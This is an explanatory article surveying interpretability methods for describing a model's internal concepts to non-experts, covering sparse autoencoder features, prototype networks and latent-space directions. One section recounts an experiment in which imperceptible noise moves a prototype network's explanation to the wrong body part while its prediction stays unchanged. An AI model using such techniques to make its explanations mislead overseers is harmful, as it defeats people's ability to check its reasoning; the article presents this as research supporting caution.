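# Explaining a model's internal concepts to non-experts in plain language

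## What a model's internal concepts are and what a description must do

Explaining a model's internal concepts in plain language is a branch of AI interpretability, the study of what AI systems learn and why they behave as they do. Most current AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose settings come from training on large amounts of data. Engineers design the training process without specifying what the network will learn. A network that sorts photographs may learn to distinguish striped fur from plain fur. A language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, may learn to distinguish flattery from honest praise. The model represents these distinctions as numbers, so someone has to put them into words before a doctor, judge or customer can use them.

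*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across different contexts. By this definition, a concept need not match anything people have a word for, so some of what a model has learned may be hard to describe.

### Activations, latent space and directions

A neural network works in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and passes on a new list. The list that a layer computes for a given input is its activation, and each slot in the list is a neuron. Real activations run to thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how things work. With two numbers, every activation is a point on a flat sheet, and the sheet as a whole, containing every activation the layer could produce, is the layer's latent space. (Models that generate images also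 have a latent space in a related sense: the space of codes from which they produce pictures.)

Suppose a layer with only two neurons has to keep track of how much red, green and blue a colour contains. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use this case as an illustration. They give each colour a direction, which one can picture as an arrow from the centre of the sheet:

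| Colour | Direction |
|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) |
| Green | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Blue | (−0.5, −0.87) |

Half-strength green then produces the activation (−0.25, 0.43), which is half as long as the green arrow. The dot product of the activation and the green direction measures how strongly green is present. It is calculated by multiplying the first numbers together, multiplying the second numbers together, and adding the results. This gives (−0.25 × −0.5) + (0.43 × 0.87), or about 0.5, the correct strength. The same calculation with the red or the blue direction gives −0.25, and a reading below zero counts as "absent".

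Adding more of the green arrow to the activation should also make the rest of the network proceed as if the input had been greener. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts in real models work like this, as directions one can measure and push along. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Researchers have steered many models along single directions, but they have also found concepts that spread over several dimensions or lie along curves.

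### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Neither neuron in the colour example stands for a colour. The first goes up for red and down for both green and blue. The second goes up for green, goes down for blue and doesn't change for red. Neurons in real networks often respond strongly to several things that people see as unrelated. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Ivanitskiy and colleagues recount a similar case in the human brain, where a neuron that became famous for responding to Jennifer Aniston also responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow.

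A leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explores in small artificial networks. A model in superposition stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap, as the three colours do with two neurons in the example above. The overlap makes concepts interfere with each other. Full-strength red and green together produce the activation (0.5, 0.87), which gives a dot product of 0.5 for both red and green instead of 1. Worse, a dark red and a medium salmon pink produce exactly the same activation, so nothing later in the network could tell them apart. Superposition works only if few concepts are present at once. If at most two of the three colours can be combined, every activation corresponds to a single colour, but salmon and white can no longer be represented. Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, and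 Barez and colleagues point to work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had more neurons than it needed.

If an activation really is a sum of a few directions from a long list, one can try to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that attempts this. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list *z* that consists mostly of zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction for each non-zero entry, scaled by that entry. In the standard version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a very large number of activations:

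‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

Here *D* is the learned set of directions. The left-hand term measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this term. Each entry, together with its direction, is a feature, and the entry's value on a given input is the feature's activation. On the colour layer, an ideal SAE would learn the three arrows and represent the half-strength green as (0, 0.5, 0).

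The best-known application of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The largest SAE in that study had 34 million features, of which about 100 were active at a time, according to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025). One feature responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge constantly. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did the interpreting.

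The formula above does not reward a feature for matching a human concept. Barez and colleagues also report that two SAEs with the same design and data but different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. They also describe absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for "starts with S" may not fire on the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" fires instead. The fact that a feature doesn't fire is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the information.

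### Prototypes and the missing names

Some models compare inputs with examples instead. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced one such model, the image classifier ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That*. It compares each patch of an image with a set of stored prototypes and bases its decision on the similarity scores. A prototype starts out as a point in latent space. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) explains that each prototype is replaced during training with the closest patch from a training image, so that there is a picture to show people. The last step is a simple linear model over the scores, which *This looks like what?* (2025) lists as one reason for calling ProtoPNet inherently interpretable.

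The network learns only from labels for whole images, with no labels for parts such as the beak or wing. Its prototypes are therefore image patches without captions. If a patch shows a red wing against leaves, the network could be responding to the wing's colour, its shape or the leaves.

A direction is only a list of numbers, but a person can choose a name for it in advance. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (Janik and Sankaran, 2022) describes an earlier method that works this way, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. A user who cares about stripes collects pictures of stripes, and a simple classifier learns to separate the model's activations for them from its activations for random pictures. The direction perpendicular to the boundary then gets the user's label, "stripes". To spare users the work of choosing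 concepts and collecting pictures, Janik and Sankaran drew 500 random directions in one experiment and used a statistical test to flag those with unusually variable effects on the model's classification. The flagged directions were worth examining, but they still had no names.

SAE features also come without names. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) calls them "unlabeled latent variables" whose meanings people must infer afterwards. A person can write out a feature's meaning, or a language model can do so after reading examples of what activates the feature. For a whole activation, a language model called a verbalizer can take the activation itself as input and write text about it. In each case the text is called a description, or a label if it is short.

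### What a description can claim

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) treats a feature description as a hypothesis about how the feature behaves. A single label can suggest several hypotheses. A reader who sees "Golden Gate Bridge" might conclude that the feature responds when the bridge comes up, that it makes the model talk about the bridge, or that the model currently has some thought about the bridge. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

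A claim about which inputs activate the feature is the easiest to check. It should predict the feature's activation on inputs that weren't used to write the description, including inputs that should not activate it. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples. The best-supported labels also hold up when tested on near misses and distinguish the feature from similar ones. Chalmers says other bridges can also activate the Golden Gate feature. Texts about the Golden Gate alone would not have revealed this. Researchers have used this kind of prediction test to score labels.

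Examples of text that activates a feature cannot establish what the feature does to the model's output. That requires changing the feature and measuring the effect. Liu and Deng set a feature to zero, leave everything else unchanged and measure how the model's scores for the next word change. They tested features whose directions pointed towards a coherent group of output words, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer". Removing one of these features changed the score of its top word more than removing a comparison feature of matched size did in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. This is good evidence for the features they selected, but in the two Gemma-2 models they examined, only about a quarter of features met their cut-offs for pointing towards a coherent group of words. For many features, a short list of promoted words would therefore probably be a poor description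 of what the feature does.

Even a successful intervention can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example in which a layer produces three numbers and the output is the sum of the second and third. The layer produces (2, 0, 1) for input A and (0, 0, 0) for input B, so the outputs are 1 and 0. An experimenter picks a direction that mixes the first two numbers equally and copies A's value along that direction into B. B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output changes to 1, so the direction appears to cause the difference between A and B. But the original difference came entirely from the third number, which the edit didn't change, since the second was zero for both inputs. The experiment shows how the model behaves when someone edits it. To claim that the unedited model works this way, the experimenter would also have to test the separate parts of the direction and the route the model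 normally uses.

Claims about what state the model is in, or what it believes, need the most support. Chalmers notes that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we knew the full statement, it could be a belief, a goal or an assumption the model is reasoning from. He raises a similar doubt about a feature labelled "sycophancy", which is active when the model flatters, because a system can flatter without having a concept of flattery.

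Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling a representation inside a language model belief-like, each a matter of degree. It should be accurate on facts the model can be expected to know. It should be coherent, so that its true-or-false reading stays the same when a sentence is rephrased and reverses when the sentence is negated. It should be uniform, working the same way across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. And the model should use it in producing its output.

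High accuracy alone is weak evidence that a description of a concept is correct. Researchers had trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. On common facts, the probes were right more than 80 percent of the time. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60 percent, about what guessing would give, even after some training on other negations. The probes had picked up something that went along with truth in the original sentences. Describing it as "the model believes this" would have been false, even though the first tests would have supported it.

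### Faithful and plausible

Researchers distinguish between an explanation's plausibility and its faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. A faithful description of a feature is one that is true of what the model represents or does. An explanation can be convincing without being at all faithful. For example, a text generator that has learned from human-written explanations will produce convincing ones whether or not they have anything to do with the model's computation. The paper gives the worrying example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful account of how the model reached it.

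Plausibility is also much easier to measure, because researchers can ask people. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so tests of faithfulness rely on indirect evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results of these tests can vary between tasks or models. For single features, Barez and colleagues warn that a clean, coherent interpretation does not show that the model uses the feature.

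A researcher who doubts a label can look up more of the inputs that activate the feature, invent counterexamples or switch the feature off. A non-expert, meaning here someone without training in machine learning, usually has only the label. Expertise in another field does not replace these checks. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) stresses that plausibility depends on what the reader already knows, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation may deceive users about how the model works. A radiologist can judge whether "irregular tumour margin" is sensible to look for in a scan, but cannot tell from that knowledge whether the feature responds to margins or to a mark left by the scanner. The radiologist may also be least likely to question a label that makes good medical sense. The choice between "responds to", "makes the model say"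 and "believes" therefore matters a great deal, because a reader without access to the activations cannot tell when the verb overstates the evidence.

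## Describing prototypes in words

Unlike a direction or a feature, a prototype comes with a picture, but it can still be hard to put into words because the network may respond to only some of what the patch shows, as with the red wing against leaves. Most research on this problem dates from before 2025 and builds on ProtoPNet.

### How ProtoPNet scores a match

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes for each species. The network divides a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions and computes a list of numbers for each position, 128 of them in one version. A prototype is a list of the same length. To compare the two, the network subtracts one list from the other, squares the differences and adds them up, which gives a squared distance *d*. It then converts the distance into a similarity score:

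similarity = log((*d* + 1) / (*d* + ε))

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A smaller distance gives a higher score. If ε is 0.0001, for example, a squared distance of 0.02 gives a score of about 3.9, and 0.3 gives about 1.5. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest score among the 49 positions, which measures how strongly the prototype's part appears somewhere in the photograph.

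In a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the bird's head scored 3.954 for similarity to a prototype from its own species and 1.447 for similarity to the head of a Brewer's sparrow. The last layer multiplies all 2,000 scores by weights and adds them up for each species, and the model picks the species with the highest total. Training pushes the weights between a prototype and other species towards zero, so the model decides mostly by what the bird resembles. On cropped photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes, and it was more accurate with two of the six networks tested.

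The scores produce the decision, so showing them to someone is faithful, but it leaves out why two patches are close. Since *d* is a single sum, it doesn't distinguish a match in colour from a match in shape or some mixture of the two. Listing the 128 separate differences wouldn't help, because they aren't labelled with properties such as colour or shape.

### What people read into a match

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, tried to reduce the ambiguity by showing more pictures. Their method, ProtoConcepts, represents each prototype as a ball in latent space instead of a single point. Every training patch inside the ball gets the same score, so a reader can see several patches and look for what they share. In one example, ProtoPNet matched a male ruby-throated hummingbird to a patch with a red throat, the feature birdwatchers use to tell males from females. The patches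 from ProtoConcepts included grey throats as well as red ones. They shared a grey head and the way it met the body, so "red throat" would probably have been too narrow a label.

They then tested whether the extra pictures helped people. For each of ten photographs, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the matching prototypes for the two species that the network rated most likely. They had to pick the species the network had predicted. With one patch per prototype, they were right 51.5 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With several patches, they were right 62.1 percent of the time, an improvement of about one answer in ten, but they still got nearly four in ten wrong.

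In a larger set of experiments, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, found that Mechanical Turk workers could predict ProtoPNet's decision 96 percent of the time. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because the workers saw the ten strongest prototypes with a class number and a confidence rating for each. A person can get the answer right by tallying the numbers, without knowing what any prototype represents.

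Their other results fit better with the ProtoConcepts study. Workers judged whether a prototype and the region it had matched were conceptually close. For ProtoPNet, they said yes 40 percent of the time. For TesNet, the best of the seven methods, they said yes only 43 percent of the time, even though they had accepted 95 percent of its prototypes as sensible parts when they saw them alone. A prototype can therefore be easy to name and still match regions that the name doesn't fit.

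*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann et al., 2022) gives an example from a ProtoPNet that sorted everyday objects. One prototype for the class "snowmobile" showed the skis, but in new photographs it matched wheels, tracks and sometimes the whole vehicle. Describing the prototype as "ski" would therefore have been wrong, even though the word fits the picture.

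ProtoPNet adds to the problem by drawing each prototype as a rectangle around the most strongly responding pixels. If those pixels lie in the background on either side of a bird, the rectangle will contain the bird. Davoodi and colleagues found cases like this and drew outlines around the responding areas instead. Anyone who writes a label from the rectangle alone may name something the network didn't respond to.

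### Altering one characteristic at a time

Even with more pictures, the reader still has to guess which visual characteristics make an image similar to the prototype. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues proposed testing the guess by changing one visual characteristic of a photograph and measuring how far the similarity score falls.

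Their program makes five altered copies of each photograph. One has less contrast and one has weaker colours. A third has shifted hues, so that a blue bird turns purple. A fourth is warped in waves, which distorts shapes, and the last has its fine texture smoothed away. The researchers tuned the strength of the alterations so that, on average, each moved the photographs the same distance in latent space. Without this step, combining a heavy blur with a slight change of colour would make texture look more important than colour.

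For each copy, the program subtracts the copy's similarity score from the original's at the same position. In an invented example, a photograph scores 4.0 against a prototype, its hue-shifted copy 2.5 and its warped copy 3.8. The drops are 1.5 for hue and 0.2 for shape, so the match depended more on colour than on shape.

To describe the prototype in general, the program averages the drops over all training photographs, giving more weight to those with a higher original score. This matters because most photographs don't contain the part, and altering them barely changes the score. Suppose a second photograph scores only 0.5, with a drop of 0.1 for hue. A plain average would be 0.8. The weighted average is (4.0 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) / (4.0 + 0.5), or about 1.3, which is closer to the drop when the part is present.

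One of the prototypes the researchers call "misleading" shows a bird's webbed feet. According to its scores, hue mattered most and shape hardly at all, although a person would probably describe it by the shape of the feet. The researchers checked this by looking up photographs of other species that scored highly against the prototype, which confirmed that it represented red feet rather than webbed ones. Hue mattered little for another prototype, which appeared to show a red eye. Its closest matches had dark and light stripes around the eye, whatever the eye's colour.

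This is a much better basis for a description than looking at a patch, because it rests on what changes the score. But the text attached to a prototype is still only a list of five characteristics with a number for each. It includes hue but not a specific color such as red, and as Ma and colleagues point out, a reader who learns that texture matters may still wonder which texture. The list also leaves out anything beyond the five characteristics, and the alterations overlap somewhat, since smoothing away texture can soften shapes too.

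The evidence that the scores are stable is also unclear. Nauta and colleagues report no significant difference between scores computed on training and test photographs, but they give very small p-values, which would normally indicate a significant difference. They did not test the text on users, reasoning that people can only say what they themselves find important, not what the network responds to. That is a good reason not to use people to judge faithfulness, but it doesn't show whether the text helps anyone.

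### Building the words in from the start

*Semantic Prototypes* (Menis-Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that forms a rule in words before choosing a prototype. It needs a written description of every image, listing the objects and their attributes. The method merges one image's description with the most similar description in the same class, keeping only what the two share. If the merged description doesn't fit any image from another class, the method keeps it and tries to merge again. The result is a rule for part or all of the class. The prototype is the image that fits the rule with the fewest extra details.

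One test of the method used computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, where the true rule for each class is known. For one class, the method correctly produced "a small metal cube and a small sphere". A box drawn around the cube could not have conveyed this, because it would not show whether the cube's size, material, colour or position mattered.

The finished rule is clear, but it describes how the classes of labelled images differ, not what a neural network has learned. A person or another model also has to write the descriptions. One could run the method on a network's own predictions, but the rule would then summarise the network's outputs without describing its latent space.

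Menis-Mastromichalakis and colleagues also ran one of the few studies that compare prototypes with and without text. Twenty doctoral students in computer science, none of whom knew about birds, studied four examples from each of two similar species and then sorted ten new photographs.

| What participants studied | Correct answers | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules only | 69.0% | 0% |
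| ProtoPNet prototypes | 77.4% | 15% |
| Randomly chosen photographs | 77.7% | 10% |
| ProtoPNet prototypes with Nauta-style text | 80.0% | 5% |
| Protodash prototypes (whole photographs, no text) | 81.4% | 20% |
| Semantic prototypes (photographs and written rules) | 83.1% | 50% |

Words without pictures did worst, and participants disagreed about what a phrase like "plain pattern on its head" looks like on a real bird. ProtoPNet's prototypes did no better than random photographs, and many participants ignored the highlighted patches. Adding text in the style of Nauta and colleagues was associated with a gain of under three points, although many participants couldn't connect the text to the pictures and ignored it. Combining a rule with a photograph did best, but it beat plain photographs from Protodash by less than two points, which is weak evidence with twenty people. The task also measured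 how well participants learned to tell birds apart, and they answered no questions about a model.

A different approach keeps the network's own prototypes and attaches words to them automatically. *Interpretable Object Recognition by Semantic Prototype Analysis* (Wan, Wang and Chen, 2024) builds its classifier, SPANet, on CLIP, a model trained to place pictures and matching captions close together in a shared latent space. In such a space, one can compare a prototype directly with phrases such as "black nape" and label it with the phrase that fits best. SPANet's explanation for one photograph was that the bird is probably a parakeet auklet because its nape is black, its breast and belly are white and its bill is shorter than its head.

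SPANet's accuracy on birds ranged from slightly higher than that of ordinary networks of the same design to almost six points lower. Its labels are less dependable than the sentence about the auklet suggests. The training data listed attributes for each species without marking where they appear, and a species got an attribute if more than half of its photographs showed it. The network could therefore learn that a species has a hooked bill without learning which region is the bill. The researchers show prototypes labelled "hook-shaped bill", "blue forehead" and "multi-coloured tail" that sit on the wrong part of the bird.

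Fifteen people chose the most convincing explanation from three systems, with the option of rejecting them all. They chose SPANet's explanations 33 percent of the time without its labels and 43 percent with them. When the labels included wrong part names, satisfaction fell by about ten points. People noticed these mistakes because parts such as wings and bills are easy to tell apart. The figures measure how plausible people found the explanations.

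Models that classify text don't require anyone to translate pictures into words. Wei and Zhu (2024), in *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification Through Prototype Learning*, describe ProtoLens, which sorts reviews into positive and negative. During training, it repeatedly moves each prototype towards the average of the three closest sentences from a pool of typical training sentences, which a reader can then see. To classify a new review, ProtoLens finds the stretch of text that best matches each prototype, and a simple linear model weighs the similarity scores.

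In one positive film review, ProtoLens matched the phrase "highly entertaining flick" to a prototype whose sentences call a film fun and recommend it, with a similarity of 0.708 and a weight of 0.985. ProtoLens classified 90.3 percent of film reviews correctly, compared with 84.6 percent for a standard language model without prototypes. Wei and Zhu did not report testing whether readers understood the explanations.

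Sentences are ambiguous in much the same way as image patches. In a negative review, ProtoLens matched "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" to a prototype represented by sentences such as "I had to force myself to sit through it". Another of that prototype's sentences comes from someone who stopped halfway. The shared concept could be boredom or just how much of a film someone watched, and the similarity score of 0.676 doesn't show which. The prototype is also only close to its example sentences, so even a perfect summary of them might not describe it perfectly.

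### When the explanation and the decision come apart

All of these methods that use a network's own prototypes assume that patches with similar activations also look similar to people. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that patches can look different to people despite having similar activations, or look similar despite having different ones.

In their first experiment, they took a photograph in which ProtoPNet had matched a head prototype to the bird's head. They then added noise too faint to see to small areas of the photograph, adjusting it step by step to raise the similarity score at the stomach and lower it at the head. ProtoPNet now matched the head prototype to the stomach, with a higher score than before, but still classified the species correctly in every case they tested. Someone with access to the input could therefore change the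 explanation without changing the answer, and a user who checked only the answer would not notice.

In the second experiment, which needed no attacker, the researchers saved the photographs of half of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEGs and trained ProtoPNet on all 200. The compression left faint marks in the images. When the researchers tested the network on an uncompressed photograph of a species from the compressed half, the similarity scores were much lower than for the compressed version, though the two looked almost the same to a person. The network had learned to rely partly on the compression marks. Yet its explanation for the compressed photograph still showed one bird part next to another, and a person would have described the match in terms of heads or wings.

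This second failure worries medical users most, because scans from different hospitals often differ in ways unrelated to disease. A user can see that a head matched to a stomach is wrong, but a match between two patches of tissue that depends on the scanner would look normal. Training on deliberately altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate. Hoffmann and colleagues presented their results as a call for caution and did not dispute that prototypes are often useful.

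### Prototypes without a name

The naming problem remained open in more recent work. *This looks like what?* reviewed 53 papers on these networks published from 2019 to 2025. It credits one recent model, LucidPPN, with making colour an explicit part of the explanation, but notes that shape and texture still go undescribed. Researchers have also used language models to write rules from prototypes of time series. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) works in the opposite direction. It starts with a word such as "Jupiter" and adjusts an image until the image's activation in a model lines up with the word's. A second model, not used to make the image, is then tested on whether it recognises what the image shows. A picture made this way could help a non-expert see what a word stands for inside a model, though this test used a model, not a person, to judge the pictures.

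Some prototypes are easy to name, but others may have no good name. *This looks like what?* describes a network for detecting ankle fractures whose prototypes lined up with an existing medical classification, so doctors already had terms for them. In mammography, however, Ma and colleagues point out that a prototype may show a type of breast tissue that is hard to describe and has no established term. A label such as "dense tissue" might be the closest available phrase and still cover many patches that the prototype doesn't match. Showing several example patches and saying that the network responds to something they share would claim less and be more accurate.

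## Describing a direction by what changes along it

If a model generates images, people can find out what a latent direction does by moving along it. They start with the code *z* for one image and add a multiple of the direction *d*:

image = *G*(*z* + α*d*)

Here *G* is the generator, the network that turns codes into images, and α sets how far to move along *d*. Raising α in equal steps produces a row of images whose codes differ only in how far they have moved. Researchers call this a latent traversal. A person, or a multimodal model (a language model that also accepts images), then describes what changes from one end of the row to the other.

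### Making a face smile

In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN's generator is trained to make images that a second network, which learns to tell real images from generated ones, will classify as real. To find a direction for smiling, they generated 500,000 faces and used a separate classifier to score each one for smiling. As in Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, the smile direction, a vector *n* of length 1, is perpendicular to the boundary between two groups, here the codes of the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces.

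The dot product of *n* and *z* shows which side of the boundary a face is on. Suppose it is −1 for a face with a neutral expression. Adding *n* to *z* once raises it to 0, and adding *n* again raises it to 1, on the smiling side. The images in between show the same person gradually starting to smile, so "the person gradually starts to smile" is a good description of the direction. A direction for pose turned the head smoothly, although its boundary only separated faces looking left from faces looking right.

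Smiles and poses are easy cases because their directions are nearly perpendicular to those for age, gender and glasses, with dot products no larger than 0.10. The dot products among age, gender and glasses were 0.38 to 0.52. Making a face older also tended to make it male, probably because older men with glasses were common in the training photographs. Describing this direction as "older" would leave out part of what changed.

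Shen and colleagues could often fix this by subtracting the overlap. The dot product of age and gender was 0.49, so they subtracted 0.49 times the gender direction from the age direction, and faces then aged without changing gender. But perpendicular directions don't guarantee that only one thing changes. The fix failed in one of the latent spaces of StyleGAN, a later GAN. Ageing a face there could also add glasses, even though the age and glasses directions were almost perpendicular and so had almost no overlap to subtract.

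### A vocabulary written by people

Shen and colleagues chose their five attributes in advance, so they could find only directions they had thought to look for. Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, began with unnamed directions and asked people what each one changed. Their GAN generated pictures of places. A random direction tends to change many things at once, so they searched for directions that left one of the generator's layers almost unchanged. They found 20 for each of 64 starting codes, or 1,280 directions, and applied each one to pictures of a cottage, a kitchen, a lake and a medina (an outdoor marketplace).

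Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one before-and-after pair at a time and described the main changes, which produced 5,120 descriptions. One worker wrote that snow had appeared, the sky had turned electric blue with eerie dark clouds, and it looked colder. To get from sentences like this to single concepts, the researchers assumed that the direction for "tall red building" is roughly the sum of the directions for "tall", "red" and "building". They then found the word directions that made this quantity as small as possible:

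‖*WE* − *D*‖² + λ‖*E*‖²

Each row of *D* is a direction that a worker described. The matching row of *W* has a 1 for every word in the description and a 0 for every other word. Each row of *E* is the direction for one word. The first term is small when the directions for the words in each description add up to the direction the worker described. The second term, with λ set to 100, keeps the word directions from growing too large. Of the 2,800 distinct terms in the descriptions, 1,372 appeared more than once.

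To test the vocabulary, the researchers gave workers a word, an image and four altered versions of the image, only one of which had been changed along the direction for that word.

| What was new in the test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The starting code | 66% |
| The combination of two words | 44% |
| The kind of scene | 39% |
| (Guessing) | 25% |

The vocabulary is informative, but some words are much more reliable than others. Among the most common words, workers scored an average of 79 percent for attributes, mostly colours and lighting, and 47 percent for geometry, such as "angle". For "table" in kitchens they scored 13 percent, worse than guessing.

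The researchers collected ten descriptions of each direction and measured how similar they were in meaning. The average similarity was only slightly higher for the chosen directions (0.393) than for random ones (0.375), even though *GANSpace* (2020), an earlier study of directions in GANs, had found that random directions have no distinctive effect. The researchers had asked workers how the scene changed, and people can find something to write about in any two different pictures. Agreement among several people is good evidence that a change is visible, but weak evidence that the direction is one of the model's concepts.

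### Withholding an unclear explanation

Some directions have no effect that anyone can name, so an automated method needs a way to decline to label them. In *Explaining Latent Representations of Generative Models with Large Multimodal Models*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built such a method around the multimodal model GPT-4-vision. They trained variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress images into short codes and rebuild them, on handwritten digits and two sets of computer-generated shapes. Each code had six numbers. They moved one number from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.6, kept the other five fixed and gave GPT-4-vision the resulting 11 images.

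They asked for a description several times. If the answers were similar in meaning, they treated the description as reliable. For *n* answers *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the certainty score is the average similarity over all pairs of different answers:

certainty = (1 / (*n*(*n* − 1))) Σ sim(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ), summed over all *i* ≠ *j*

Suppose there are three answers, with similarities of 0.9 between the first and second, 0.8 between the first and third, and 0.7 between the second and third. The certainty is 0.8. The threshold was 0.7434, so the system would show an explanation, and it would choose the first answer because that one is closest to the others on average. Below the threshold, the system reports that there is no clear explanation. (The paper's own formula divides by half as much, which would double every score, so it isn't certain what scale the threshold is on.)

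To set the threshold, the researchers judged whether a person could see a clear pattern in each row of images. The score separated clear rows from unclear ones with an AUC of 0.97, meaning that a randomly chosen clear row would score higher than a randomly chosen unclear one about 97 percent of the time. Three datasets, three VAEs for each and six numbers per code make 54 rows, and the published figures work out exactly if 49 were clear and five were unclear. Five unclear rows are too few to show how well the rule withholds bad explanations.

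Agreement also doesn't rule out a mistake that GPT-4-vision makes every time. In one example that passed the threshold, the angle of a wall changed but the explanation described a change in background colour. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4-vision reported colour changes too often and often missed changes in size, position and orientation. When several properties changed together, it typically named only one of them.

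### Writing the model's structure into the prompt

In a follow-up, Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *LatentExplainer*, tried to reduce invented explanations by telling the multimodal model how the generative model was supposed to be organised. For example, engineers design some models so that each part of the code controls a separate property. In symbols, with α and β standing for any two different values:

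*p*(*z*ᵢ | *z*ⱼ = α) = *p*(*z*ᵢ | *z*ⱼ = β)

LatentExplainer uses a formula in which one latent variable *z*ᵢ (a single number in the code or a direction) behaves the same whatever value another variable *z*ⱼ takes. It translates the formula with a small dictionary, in which *p*(*z*ᵢ | ·) becomes "pattern of change" and the equals sign becomes "same". It then makes two rows of images. Both rows move along the direction being explained, but the second starts from a code already moved along a different direction. The prompt includes the statement that the rows "show the same pattern of change despite other variations", a request to describe the pattern, and the option to answer "No clear explanation".

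If one row shows a face getting lighter hair and a wider smile while the other shows only the hair getting lighter, the shared pattern is lighter hair. LatentExplainer has similar prompts for models in which variables work in groups and for models in which some variables control a known property. It also keeps the certainty score, with a threshold of 0.2617.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on faces, animals, churches and simple shapes, using VAEs and diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They compared the explanations with ones written by three annotators. The table gives some GPT-4o results on ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording from 0 to 100.

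| What GPT-4o used | Animals (diffusion model) | Churches (Stable Diffusion) | Faces (VAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and a plain question | 14.8 | 26.7 | 37.1 |
| Certainty score added | 11.5 | 28.3 | 32.7 |
| Structure prompt added | 31.6 | 35.3 | 48.8 |
| Both added | 37.8 | 38.1 | 55.7 |

In most tests the structure prompt helped much more than the certainty score did. One exception was a VAE trained on 3D shapes, where the certainty score alone raised ROUGE-L from 30.6 to 39.9 and adding the prompt raised it only to 40.0.

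These gains probably overstate the improvement in accuracy. The annotators received the same prompts as the multimodal models, so the structure prompt may have brought GPT-4o's wording closer to theirs partly by giving both the same hint. The prompt also presents the intended structure as a fact, so GPT-4o would be told to look for a single shared pattern even if training had failed to separate two properties.

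The hint is strongest when the prompt names a property. For a VAE with variables tied to smiling, LatentExplainer reported "an increase in the intensity of the smile from left to right", with a certainty of 0.72. The description may well be right, but the prompt for this kind of model names the property, here "smile". An independent test would leave that word out of the prompt.

### Steering a feature with an empty image

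Models that only take in images have no generator to show what a direction does. Vision-language models offer another way, because they contain a vision encoder, which turns an image into activations, and a language model that writes about them. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the activations in the middle of the encoder. They then gave the model a plain white image and strengthened one feature at every position in it:

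*h* → *h* + α*d*ᵢ

Here *h* is the activation at one position, *d*ᵢ is the feature's direction and α is the strength. The prompt contained a statement that the image highlighted some visual element and an instruction to give a one-sentence description. This method is quick and doesn't require collecting example images.

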